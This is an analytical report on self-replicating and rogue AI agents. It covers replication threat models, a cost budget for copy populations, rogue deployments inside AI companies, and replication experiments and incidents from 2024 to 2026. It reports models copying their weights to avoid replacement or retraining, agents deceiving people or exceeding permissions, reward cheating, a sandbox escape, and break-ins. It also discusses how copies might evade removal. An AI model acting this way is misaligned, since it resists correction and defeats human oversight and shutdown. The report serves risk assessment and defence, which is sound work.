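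In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without their direction. But they think breeders have less control than the comparison with farming suggests. According to Boudry, they point out that open-weight models are easy to copy and modify, so many users influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan, and that this made dogs more varied rather than uniformly dangerous.

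*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of complicated AI systems can judge them only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. This is a good objection to relying on domestication, because a company may run millions of copies of a model with the same hidden fault, whereas a farmer who misjudges a bull endangers only a few people. But the objection shows only that breeders can make mistakes, which is weaker than Hendrycks's claim that competition will systematically favour selfish systems.

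Both sides agree that feral AI would be difficult to clear up if it could evolve, because each clean-up would tend to spare the copies best able to evade it, and their descendants would inherit that ability. Boudry compares this with antibiotic resistance, but he expects a long contest with no outright winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

Harris's model covers a case between selective breeding and evolution in the wild. AI programs design their successors, while people decide how much computing each program gets, which determines its fitness. Because the changes are no longer small and random, fitness need not rise, and a line of programs could keep designing worse successors until it died out. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing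 a "locked" copy, which then makes only exact copies of itself. Exact copying would end evolution in an ordinary population, but here it preserves the best designs so far while other programs continue to produce new ones.

In this model, the programs that replicate most successfully may also not be the ones people want. If a program can gain computing both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, and the two gains add together, selection increases both usefulness and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing by performance on well-defined tasks, without relying on human judgement. That would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but Phan and colleagues found that agents also cheat on tasks with clear right answers. A test that programs can cheat on would reward those that cheat best, and their successors could inherit that behaviour.

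## The argument that self-copying AI could not be shut down

In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each AI program gets, so they can always give a program none. They would lose that control over agents that obtained computers for themselves. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". By their definition, an AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

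- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another.

Scaffolding is the ordinary program around a model that passes it instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. Because the model chooses the actions, an agent built this way could look for another way in when a patch blocked its first attack, which the Slammer worm could not do.

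The definition does not require an agent to steal its own weights or escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. Testers can estimate the harm from a model below the threshold by looking at what it does in a limited time on a limited number of machines. Once a model passes the threshold, they have to consider what it might do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The copies could spend their earnings on more copies, on faster computers or on training more capable successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm if enough copies committed them. Kinniment and colleagues did not predict that any system would reach this scale.

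In November 2024, METR, where most of them worked, set out a threat model (a description of how a harm could come about) for what it called "rogue replication". METR defines this as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down.

### Three kinds of copy

An AI agent consists of a model, its scaffolding, and the instructions and notes that distinguish it from other agents. It does not have to copy all of them to replicate.

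The most complete kind of copy includes the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying its weights, application code and supporting software on other machines without human supervision. Such a copy is as self-sufficient as a worm, since it needs only a working computer and a connection. But the weights are large. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that would take more than nine days over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, or about 17 minutes over a fast link between data centres. Holding the weights in memory would take 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

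An agent can also leave the model where it is and copy only its instructions and notes. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, stores these in a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes. The model usually runs on a company's computers, and the agent sends it requests over the internet. To reproduce, the agent would have to get a server, install OpenClaw, upload its files and give the copy a way to use the model. The upload would take a fraction of a second even on the slow home connection.

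An ordinary program can copy itself using fixed routines and use an AI model only for particular problems, such as how to attack an unfamiliar computer. If it lost access to the model, it might still spread, but only as a conventional worm does.

| What the agent or program copies | Where the model runs | Who can cut a copy off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and supporting software | On computers the agent has obtained | Whoever controls each computer |
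| A few text files | Usually on a company's computers | The company that runs the model, or whoever controls each server |
| A program that consults a model | Either | The company, if it runs the model; otherwise whoever controls each computer |

A copy that relies on a hosted model has low closure in the most important respect, because it cannot run the model itself. It resembles a machine in the broadcast architecture, which stops when the broadcast stops. If the company hosting the model blocked every such copy, existing copies would stop working and new ones would not work either.

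The company would first have to find the copies. Model providers together handle trillions of words a day, and a copy's requests may look much like those of any other customer's agent. A blocked copy might also move to another provider or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects, so no provider could revoke its access. Dependence on a hosted model is therefore a strong safeguard only while open-weight models are too weak to run the agent.

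### The argument and its premises

The argument that people could not shut down a spreading population of agents has five premises.

1. An agent can get the weights of a sufficiently capable model.
2. It can get computing power to run them on.
3. It can set up working copies, which can do the same in their turn.
4. New copies appear faster than people remove old ones.
5. The agent wants to spread, or someone has told it to.

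The conclusion is that no single switch would stop a self-copying AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the usual safety measures, such as monitoring requests to a model or shutting down servers, would no longer work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a growing population on scattered machines that no one owns, with "no single off switch". For their RepliBench tests, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided the ability to self-replicate into similar parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, replicating onto new computers and persisting there. Their list leaves out the fifth premise because it covers only what an agent can do.

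Once working copies run on machines with different owners, no single action will stop them all, but people might still be able to remove every copy. No single action could stop the Morris worm either, yet most sites were rid of it in two days. The stronger conclusion, that people could not shut the population down at all, requires the fourth premise to hold even when people try hard to remove the copies.

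The premise about weights looks doubtful for the most capable models, because their developers guard them. According to Wiblin (2026), two people have to approve access to the weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agent that took over one employee's account would still have to deceive a second person. In May 2026 Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Wiblin knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. But an agent could use an open-weight model without stealing anything, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. Better security at the leading companies would therefore limit how capable rogue agents could be, but would not prevent them altogether.

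Computing power is harder to get, because agents would have to buy or steal it. Current agents also seem to be bad at making money. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, made nothing in any of four runs. An agent might do better by stealing computing power, or by working for less than a human could live on. Gaming computers and small data centres around the world contain powerful processors, some of which can be rented with hardly any check on the customer. Agents could also pay people to buy equipment for them. These methods could plausibly support hundreds of copies, but a population that spent millions of dollars would attract attention, and governments could restrict access to the most advanced chips.

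The third premise, about working copies, mostly concerns routine work such as renting a server, moving files and installing software. Every step has to succeed. If there are ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, only about 35 per cent of attempts produce a working copy. But the agent can read the error message and try again, and it can leave notes so that its copies avoid the same mistake. Failures therefore make copying take more effort but mostly don't prevent it. Agents have already copied themselves in controlled tests.

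### Whether people could remove the copies

The premise about removal is the most disputed. To last for weeks, an agent would have to keep its accounts alive, set up backups and communicate with them without leaving suspicious traces. Wiblin points out that cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring data would all have to be consistent with one another. A single mistake could expose the agent, and each new copy would create more records for investigators to find.

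In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged rogue replication very unlikely from models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months, unless progress sped up sharply. A major reason was that it expected agents to need far more reliability when police and fraud investigators were looking for them. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

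That forecast also relied on METR's expectation that models would fail at least half the time on software tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours. The forecast ran only to the spring of 2026. By then, according to Wiblin, the best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which would help them evade people. The case against the fourth premise now depends much more on those weaknesses than on any lack of technical skill.

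Shutting down such an AI also depends on people making the effort. An agent that paid its bills and did useful work might not break any law just by running, and many people might see no reason to track it down. Anyone who tried would need help from every country where copies were running. The copies could also split into groups with separate accounts and different methods, so that finding one group would not expose the others. Even malware run by human criminals can be difficult to eliminate. In 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind the malicious program Emotet and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. Rogue agents would have to rebuild without the human help that Emotet presumably had.

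These replies make it plausible that a small, quiet population could survive for a long time. They give much less reason to think that a population could keep growing, because growth requires more money, more computers and more contact with people who might report it.

People could also take drastic measures if ordinary policing failed. They might shut down parts of the internet, release another AI to hunt the copies, or set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Each measure could fail and could do enormous damage, so a government would hesitate to use any of them against copies that were only a nuisance.

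### Whether an agent would try

The last premise concerns propensity, which is whether a system tries to do something, rather than capability, which is whether it can. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* accepts that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. Kinniment and colleagues tested capability separately from propensity. When a model refused an unethical task, they replaced the refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue.

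An agent without a lasting goal of spreading might still copy itself, either as a means to something else, as Omohundro predicted, or simply to do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down, and one way to do this is to copy itself.

A person could also tell an agent to spread. Safety training offers little protection, because anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. Computer worms also spread without motives of their own, because people released them out of curiosity, for money or to cause trouble. The premise is therefore fairly secure if it includes deliberate release, but much less so if it covers only agents that start spreading on their own.

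### A budget for a population of copies

A simple budget combines the second, third and fourth premises. Suppose each copy earns $3 an hour, costs $2 an hour to run, and costs $50 to set up. These figures are invented to show which quantities matter.

Each copy has $1 an hour left over. If N copies pool their surplus and reinvest it continuously, they can set up N/50 new copies an hour. With E for earnings, C for running costs and S for the cost of setting up a working copy, the population grows at the rate

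dN/dt = N × (E − C)/S

and its doubling time is

T = 0.69 × S/(E − C)

The doubling time here is 0.69 × 50 hours, or about 35 hours. If nobody removed any copies and earnings did not fall, one copy would become a thousand in about two weeks and a million in about four.

Each copy's earnings would fall before then. For a million copies to earn $3 an hour each, they would have to bring in $3 million an hour, or about $26 billion a year. Suppose customers will pay only $30,000 an hour in total for the copies' work. The population can then grow to 10,000 before the copies start competing for the same money. At 15,000, each one earns $2 an hour, just enough to cover its costs, and growth stops.

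The same budget shows how quickly defenders would have to remove copies to shrink the population. A copy takes S/(E − C) hours to earn the cost of a replacement, which is 50 hours in this example. If defenders remove the average copy sooner than that, R falls below 1 and the population shrinks. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Earnings per hour | Running cost per hour | Cost of a working copy | Doubling time | Longest average life for R to stay below 1 |
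|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3.00 | $2.00 | $50 | About 35 hours | 50 hours |
| Computing becomes dearer | $3.00 | $2.90 | $50 | About 14 days | About 3 weeks |
| Only one set-up in three works | $3.00 | $2.00 | $150 | About 4 days | About 6 days |
| Earnings halve | $1.50 | $2.00 | $50 | Shrinks | No limit |
| Earnings halve, but computing is stolen | $1.50 | Nothing | $50 | About 23 hours | About 33 hours |

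Raising the hourly cost of computing by 90 cents slows growth tenfold, because it removes nine-tenths of the surplus. Measures that raise the copies' costs without stopping them can therefore give investigators weeks instead of days. Identity checks by companies that rent out computers would help even if a determined agent could get round them, because they would raise the cost of each new copy.

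A copy that earns less than it spends uses up its savings. One with $50 that loses 50 cents an hour lasts 100 hours. The four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing suggest that copies paying for their computing would currently lose money, although four days is a short time to start a business.

Theft changes the result by removing the running cost. In the last row, agents that could not support themselves honestly multiply faster than the paying ones in the original example. But the owners of stolen computers may notice that their machines have slowed down or that their bills have risen. The agents' ability to gain computers faster than they lost them to defenders would depend on keeping each one for more than about 33 hours on average.

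### Danger inside the developer's own systems

Some AI safety researchers worry less about AI agents that have escaped than about those running inside their developers' own systems. An agent there already has weights, electricity and some of the best computers in the world, so it does not have to earn money or spread. Companies also use such agents to write their software and help develop the next models, which gives the agents opportunities for sabotage. Wiblin compares an AI company to the banks that Willie Sutton supposedly robbed because "that's where the money is", though a rogue AI would be after computing power.

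METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored those models.

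It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could use, and hide it from casual oversight. But according to METR's *Progress Report*, they could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

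METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Extra computing power can help an agent do this. In one case that Wiblin recounts, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular model through an account that had no credit left, so it found a different model online for free and used that. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

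METR had better access than in its earlier assessments, but companies could redact information and could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. The findings cover only mid-February to mid-March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

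A company controls the machines that a rogue deployment on its own premises runs on, so it can search them all and, as a last resort, turn them off. Such a deployment is easier to start than a population of agents outside the company, but it is also easier to end if the company finds out in time. The break-in at Hugging Face, which came after METR's assessment, showed that agents could do harm outside the company before anyone stopped them, and without first establishing themselves on the internet.

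Those who consider agents inside AI companies the greater danger also argue that rogue agents outside would soon fall behind. Rogue agents would have to hide, earn money and improve themselves with a tiny fraction of the leading companies' computing power. Meanwhile, those companies would be running millions of more capable agents and trusting them with sensitive work. This is a good reason to doubt that a moderately capable rogue population could take over the world, though an obsolete model could still run scams or hold hospitals to ransom.

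The comparison would change if governments or companies decided to slow AI development. Rogue agents would not be bound by that decision and might begin to catch up. Any group of governments able to enforce a slowdown could presumably also keep most advanced chips from the agents. But finding the last few copies could be harder than supervising a handful of large companies whose locations are known.

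One danger can also lead to the other. An agent that started a small deployment inside a company might use it to copy the weights to an outside computer, giving a population outside the company a far more capable model than anyone could download. The agent's main remaining obstacle might be the requirement that a second person approve access to the weights.

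## What experiments on self-copying AI have found

Researchers have tested self-copying AI in two ways. In a capability test, they tell an agent to copy itself and count how often it succeeds. In a propensity test, they count how often an agent tries to copy itself when it has an opportunity, and perhaps a reason, but hasn't been told to.

Results depend on how much of the work the researchers do beforehand. An agent that already has the password to a second computer has a far easier job than one that must find a suitable computer, get into it and avoid notice. Between early 2025 and late 2026, researchers left more of the work to the agent, but no published test has required an agent to do all of it.

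### Testing the parts separately

In April 2025, Black and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many parts of self-replication and were improving rapidly. The models could rent servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running.

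The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The scoring was lenient, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time will pass slightly more than half the time, since 1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52. An agent could often keep spreading with nine failures for every success, but not if each failure alerted somebody.

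The AI Security Institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. However, RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately. An agent that completed each part 60 per cent of the time would complete four in a row about 13 per cent of the time.

### The first complete copies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested an easy version of the whole task. In December 2024 they reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves, Meta's in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. They concluded that AI had crossed a "red line". A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, argued that the result was concerning in some ways but not in others. It found statistical gaps and pointed out that the models had copied themselves only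 to a separate filesystem (an organised area of storage). It also suggested that researchers could learn a lot by running the same controlled test on models of different abilities.

In 2025 the Fudan team (Pan, Dai and colleagues) tested 32 AI systems, many more than before. They gave each system access to the place where its copy was to go, and 11 copied themselves. One of these, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70 per cent of its trials. It has 32 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a single data-centre processor.

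The Fudan tests showed that copying a model is not technically demanding once an agent has access. This does not by itself show a new danger, because ordinary programs have been able to copy a folder and run its contents for decades, and the Morris worm did so across a network in 1988. Access and what happens after the copying therefore matter more.

### Whether models copy themselves without instructions

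Most evidence about whether models tend to copy themselves comes from situations that researchers designed to elicit this behaviour. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers whose shared software starts, stops and duplicates programs. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, more than half of these models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure.

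That finding is weaker evidence of a wish to spread than it may seem, because operators of such clusters routinely start extra copies of a busy service, and the software exists partly to make this easy. An agent that starts too many copies may be doing its assigned job badly. This could still be dangerous, since the copies use the same computers whether the agent is trying to meet a deadline or to survive. But a clear limit on the number of copies would probably stop an agent that is trying to meet a deadline, and might not stop one that wants to survive.

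*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 risk report from Shanghai, tests an agent that has to keep a service running under threat of termination, and the same difficulty arises. If the agent copies itself, it may be protecting itself, or it may be protecting the service as instructed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a version of the test in which the service is safe and only the agent is due to be shut down.

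Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they came across information that a different model would replace them. In the same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When it then had an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

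The control rate was so low that something about the prospect of retraining must have caused most of the attempts. But the researchers supplied both the motive and the opportunity. The experiments show that a model can treat copying as a means to an end, much as Omohundro predicted, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models became more capable. This is reassuring about typical behaviour but doesn't rule out rare attempts. If 1,000 independent runs contain no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand. A company running a million such agents could then see up to about 3,000 attempts, unless its safeguards discouraged them.

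### Copying from one machine to the next

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first test in which agents had to break into a machine and then copy a model onto it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports more than 1,000 trials. In each trial, the agent started on one computer with instructions to take control of a second, copy a model's weights and scaffolding to it, and start the model there. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

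Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers, so the agents based on them could not reach their own weights and copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. The Qwen models copied themselves. The table gives the success rates with and without the trials in which a model refused to take part.

| Model in the agent | Weights it copied | Trials | Refusals | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all trials |
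|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
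| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

The samples are small, but the rise across the three Claude releases is too large to be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8 to 31 per cent for Opus 4.5 and about 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Leaving out refusals is the right way to measure capability, since a model that declines has not shown what it can do. The last column is closer to what would happen if someone gave the same instructions to an unmodified model. The refusals are weak evidence of how inclined the models are to replicate, because the Qwen models often objected to unauthorised access rather than to replication itself, and the researchers could sometimes avoid a refusal by describing the task differently.

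The older Claude models could break into the second machine but had trouble getting a working copy onto it. Opus 4 took full control of the machine in all 36 trials, but it moved the weights across in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 trials, moved the weights in all 35 and got a working copy in 29. Almost all the improvement therefore came in the routine work of moving large files and setting up software. When the open-weight models failed late in the process, it was usually because the transfer took too long or the agent ran out of room for its working notes.

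Opus 4.6's score also overstates how well a line of copies would do. The copy it leaves behind is a Qwen model, which succeeds 19 per cent of the time, and this weaker model would have to make the next copy. Von Neumann set out to avoid this loss of ability from parent to offspring.

#### Chains of copies

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one version, they saved the state of each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and started the next attempt from it, against a different target. Excluding refusals, 19 per cent of attempts succeeded at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. With a single try at each step, all three would succeed about once in a thousand times.

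In the best-known experiment, researchers rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The agent copied itself to the second machine and passed on the prompt, and each new copy did the same until all four machines had one. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the run.

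The chain shows that a copy can inherit the ability to copy, which is the defining property of a replicator. It does not show exponential growth. Each copy made one more, so the number of copies went from one to two to three to four. Exponential growth would require an R above 1. If a copy attacks m suitable machines before someone removes it, and succeeds with probability p each time, then

R = m × p

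At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent success rate, R rises above 1 if the average copy finds more than three suitable machines. At a 6 per cent success rate, the average copy would have to find about 17. Copies would probably have enough time, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and the researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the machines must be reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a powerful processor, and the researchers think finding enough of them is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

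#### How much the researchers had prepared

Each target in the test was deliberately built with a single flaw that was easy to exploit, and with the login details for the rest of the machine stored where real websites rarely keep them. It had no firewall and no software to detect intruders. The prompt named the target, so the agent did not have to look for one. The prompt also included an instruction to replicate, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would try to do so without being told.

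Another practical objection is that model weights are large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than a day to send over a home connection of 10 megabits a second. A transfer that large is easy to notice on many networks, but it might look normal in a company that works with AI, where people regularly move such files. Some agents also avoided sending the file. Without any suggestion from the researchers, they worked out that the weights were available on a public site and downloaded them to the new machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

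Because of these objections, we should expect lower success rates against real companies. The objections affect the later steps less, because moving and starting a model takes much the same work however hard the machine was to break into. The researchers also used general-purpose scaffolding and did not train any model for the task, whereas a determined attacker could build specialised scaffolding and train a model to use it.

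### A worm that used the computers it captured

The next test, reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), put an AI-driven worm into a larger and more varied network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers released the worm on this isolated network 15 times, for seven days each time. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average was about five.

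Most of the machines were too weak to run a language model, so Guan and colleagues used two kinds of copy. When the worm captured a machine with a powerful processor, it installed an open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines sent their prompts to one of these models. The worm could therefore spread to devices that could not hold the model's weights, and its owner would have paid nothing for the computing.

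They present the lack of any central machine as an obstacle to defenders, but the copies depend on a few powerful machines to reason. If defenders found and disabled those machines, the other copies would be unable to reason, although a copy that reached another powerful machine in time could restore that ability.

The worm was also more adaptable than Code Red or Slammer. In the tests, it read public warnings about three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended and exploited the flaws. Defenders would therefore have to fix many weaknesses at once, or divide their network so that a copy in one part could not reach the rest.

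It was much slower than either of them. Growing from one copy to about 21 in seven days takes a little over four doublings, or one every 38 hours on average, compared with one every 8.5 seconds for Slammer. Early growth was probably faster, because the average includes the time after the easiest targets were gone. Even so, a team of people could respond to an outbreak at that speed if they noticed it.

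The 62 per cent is unreliable as a forecast, mainly because nobody tried to stop the worm during the tests. Guan and colleagues had also planted common weaknesses on the machines. Even so, in an average week the worm failed to copy itself to about 13 of them. But they deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide and included others to contain it, so a criminal's version could be harder to find.

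Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to elaborate scaffolding, which broke each attack into phases and gave the model relevant technical information as needed. Earlier evaluations had found that models small enough to run on one processor lacked the skill for such work. If Guan and colleagues are right, those evaluations gave the models too little support and underestimated what they could do, and part of the worm's capability came from its human designers. They have restricted the code to researchers they vet, which is sensible for a worm but makes the result harder for others to check.

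### Anthropic's study of cheap devices

Both experiments needed at least some powerful processors, which are scarce and usually watched by their owners. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether a replicator could manage without such processors. They concluded that small models might be months away from copying themselves across devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. The study had several parts, which news reports sometimes confused.

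In one part, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, adds that the researchers set up the boxes by hand and that the model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. This part showed that cheap hardware could run a model, but it did not involve self-copying.

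A second part tested installation on unfamiliar hardware, where an ordinary program's fixed routines would often fail. An agent running a 9-billion-parameter model got another small model working on eight of nine types of device. The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies. Success at the set-up task then rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Copies with identical weights can therefore improve from one generation to the next, because they inherit different notes.

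The third part tested whether an agent could spread between devices. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started an agent on one, with instructions to find the others and install a working model on each. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

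As 量子位 explains, GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters, so this was again a strong model distributing a weaker one. Smaller models in the study could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, so the installed model probably could not have continued the spread by itself.

#### How fast such a replicator would spread

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. The television boxes' speed of 0.39 tokens a second helps explain why. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens of commands and notes to set up one copy, it would need about 36 hours, not counting failed attempts or the time to transfer the weights.

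Slow growth can still produce a large population if nobody interferes. 量子位 reports a comparison with Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million members at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would reach that figure in about seven weeks. To make the population shrink, defenders would have to disable the average copy within about four days. They had only twelve seconds with Slammer, but the owner of a cheap television box may never check it for a worm.

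By the same estimate, all two million devices combined would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre processors. The population would be hard to eliminate because it would be so scattered, but it would be poorly suited to training better models or competing with an AI company.

#### Criticism and the forecast

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his objections that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the tests were simplified and lacked some security measures. According to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns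 Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), the difficulties the experiment revealed "necessarily tempered" its finding.

Kurtzer's objection about open access is the strongest, because a worm that can enter every machine without a password has a far higher R than it would on real devices, many of which have some protection. The explicit instructions matter less, because a criminal would give them too. They are a fair part of a capability test, but a test that includes them can't show whether a model would spread by choice.

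Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also suggest that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. As of 5 December 2026, with a few weeks left, no published test appeared to have confirmed the first prediction.

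Palisade's results make the first step look plausible, since Qwen3.6-27B is below the size limit and already copied itself from machine to machine in May. But it did so on data-centre processors with familiar software. The second step is less certain, because even if a small model matched GLM-5.2 on eight open machines, that would not show it could get into real devices or run fast enough on them to replace the copies it lost.

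### Which marks of a runaway replicator the tests have shown

A hazard counts as a runaway replicator if it multiplies, finds its own resources and needs no human decision for each copy. The table applies these three criteria to the four tests in which an agent made complete copies of a model or of itself.

| Test | Multiplication | Found resources | No human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025 | First generation only | No, the agents already had access | Yes, once researchers had started the agent |
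| Palisade's chain across four machines, May 2026 | Three generations, with one copy in each | In part, on machines that researchers had prepared | Yes, after one prompt |
| The worm on 33 machines, June 2026 | Up to seven generations | In part, since it used captured processors but relied on planted weaknesses | Yes, for seven days |
| Anthropic's eight machines, October 2026 | Yes, but of a weaker model than the one in charge | No, access was open | In part, since the researchers' software launched the agents |

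Laboratory experiments have now firmly established that AI agents can multiply, and that they can do so without a human step after a person gives the first instruction. The evidence is weakest for the third feature, the use of found resources. The worm on 33 machines came closest to showing it, because it ran on processors it had captured, but the researchers had made sure that the network contained suitable processors and ways to reach them. No test has shown that an agent could keep finding both on the internet, and none required an agent to earn money for its computing.

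The tests also don't measure R under realistic conditions, because nobody was removing copies. Researchers cannot responsibly release a worm on the internet to find out, but they could add a defending team to an isolated network, vary how quickly the team responds, and see at what point the population of copies starts to shrink. This would be more useful to anyone planning a defence than another high success rate against unmonitored machines.

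### Real incidents in 2026

Several AI models broke into real computer systems in 2026, but none is publicly known to have copied itself in the process. Public accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, do not describe the agents copying a model's weights to new machines and running them there.

Anthropic's models also entered real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but the environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was running them without some of the safeguards it applies to public versions. In an earlier case, a Claude Mythos model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment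 for testing software, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the escape involved no weight transfer or replication.

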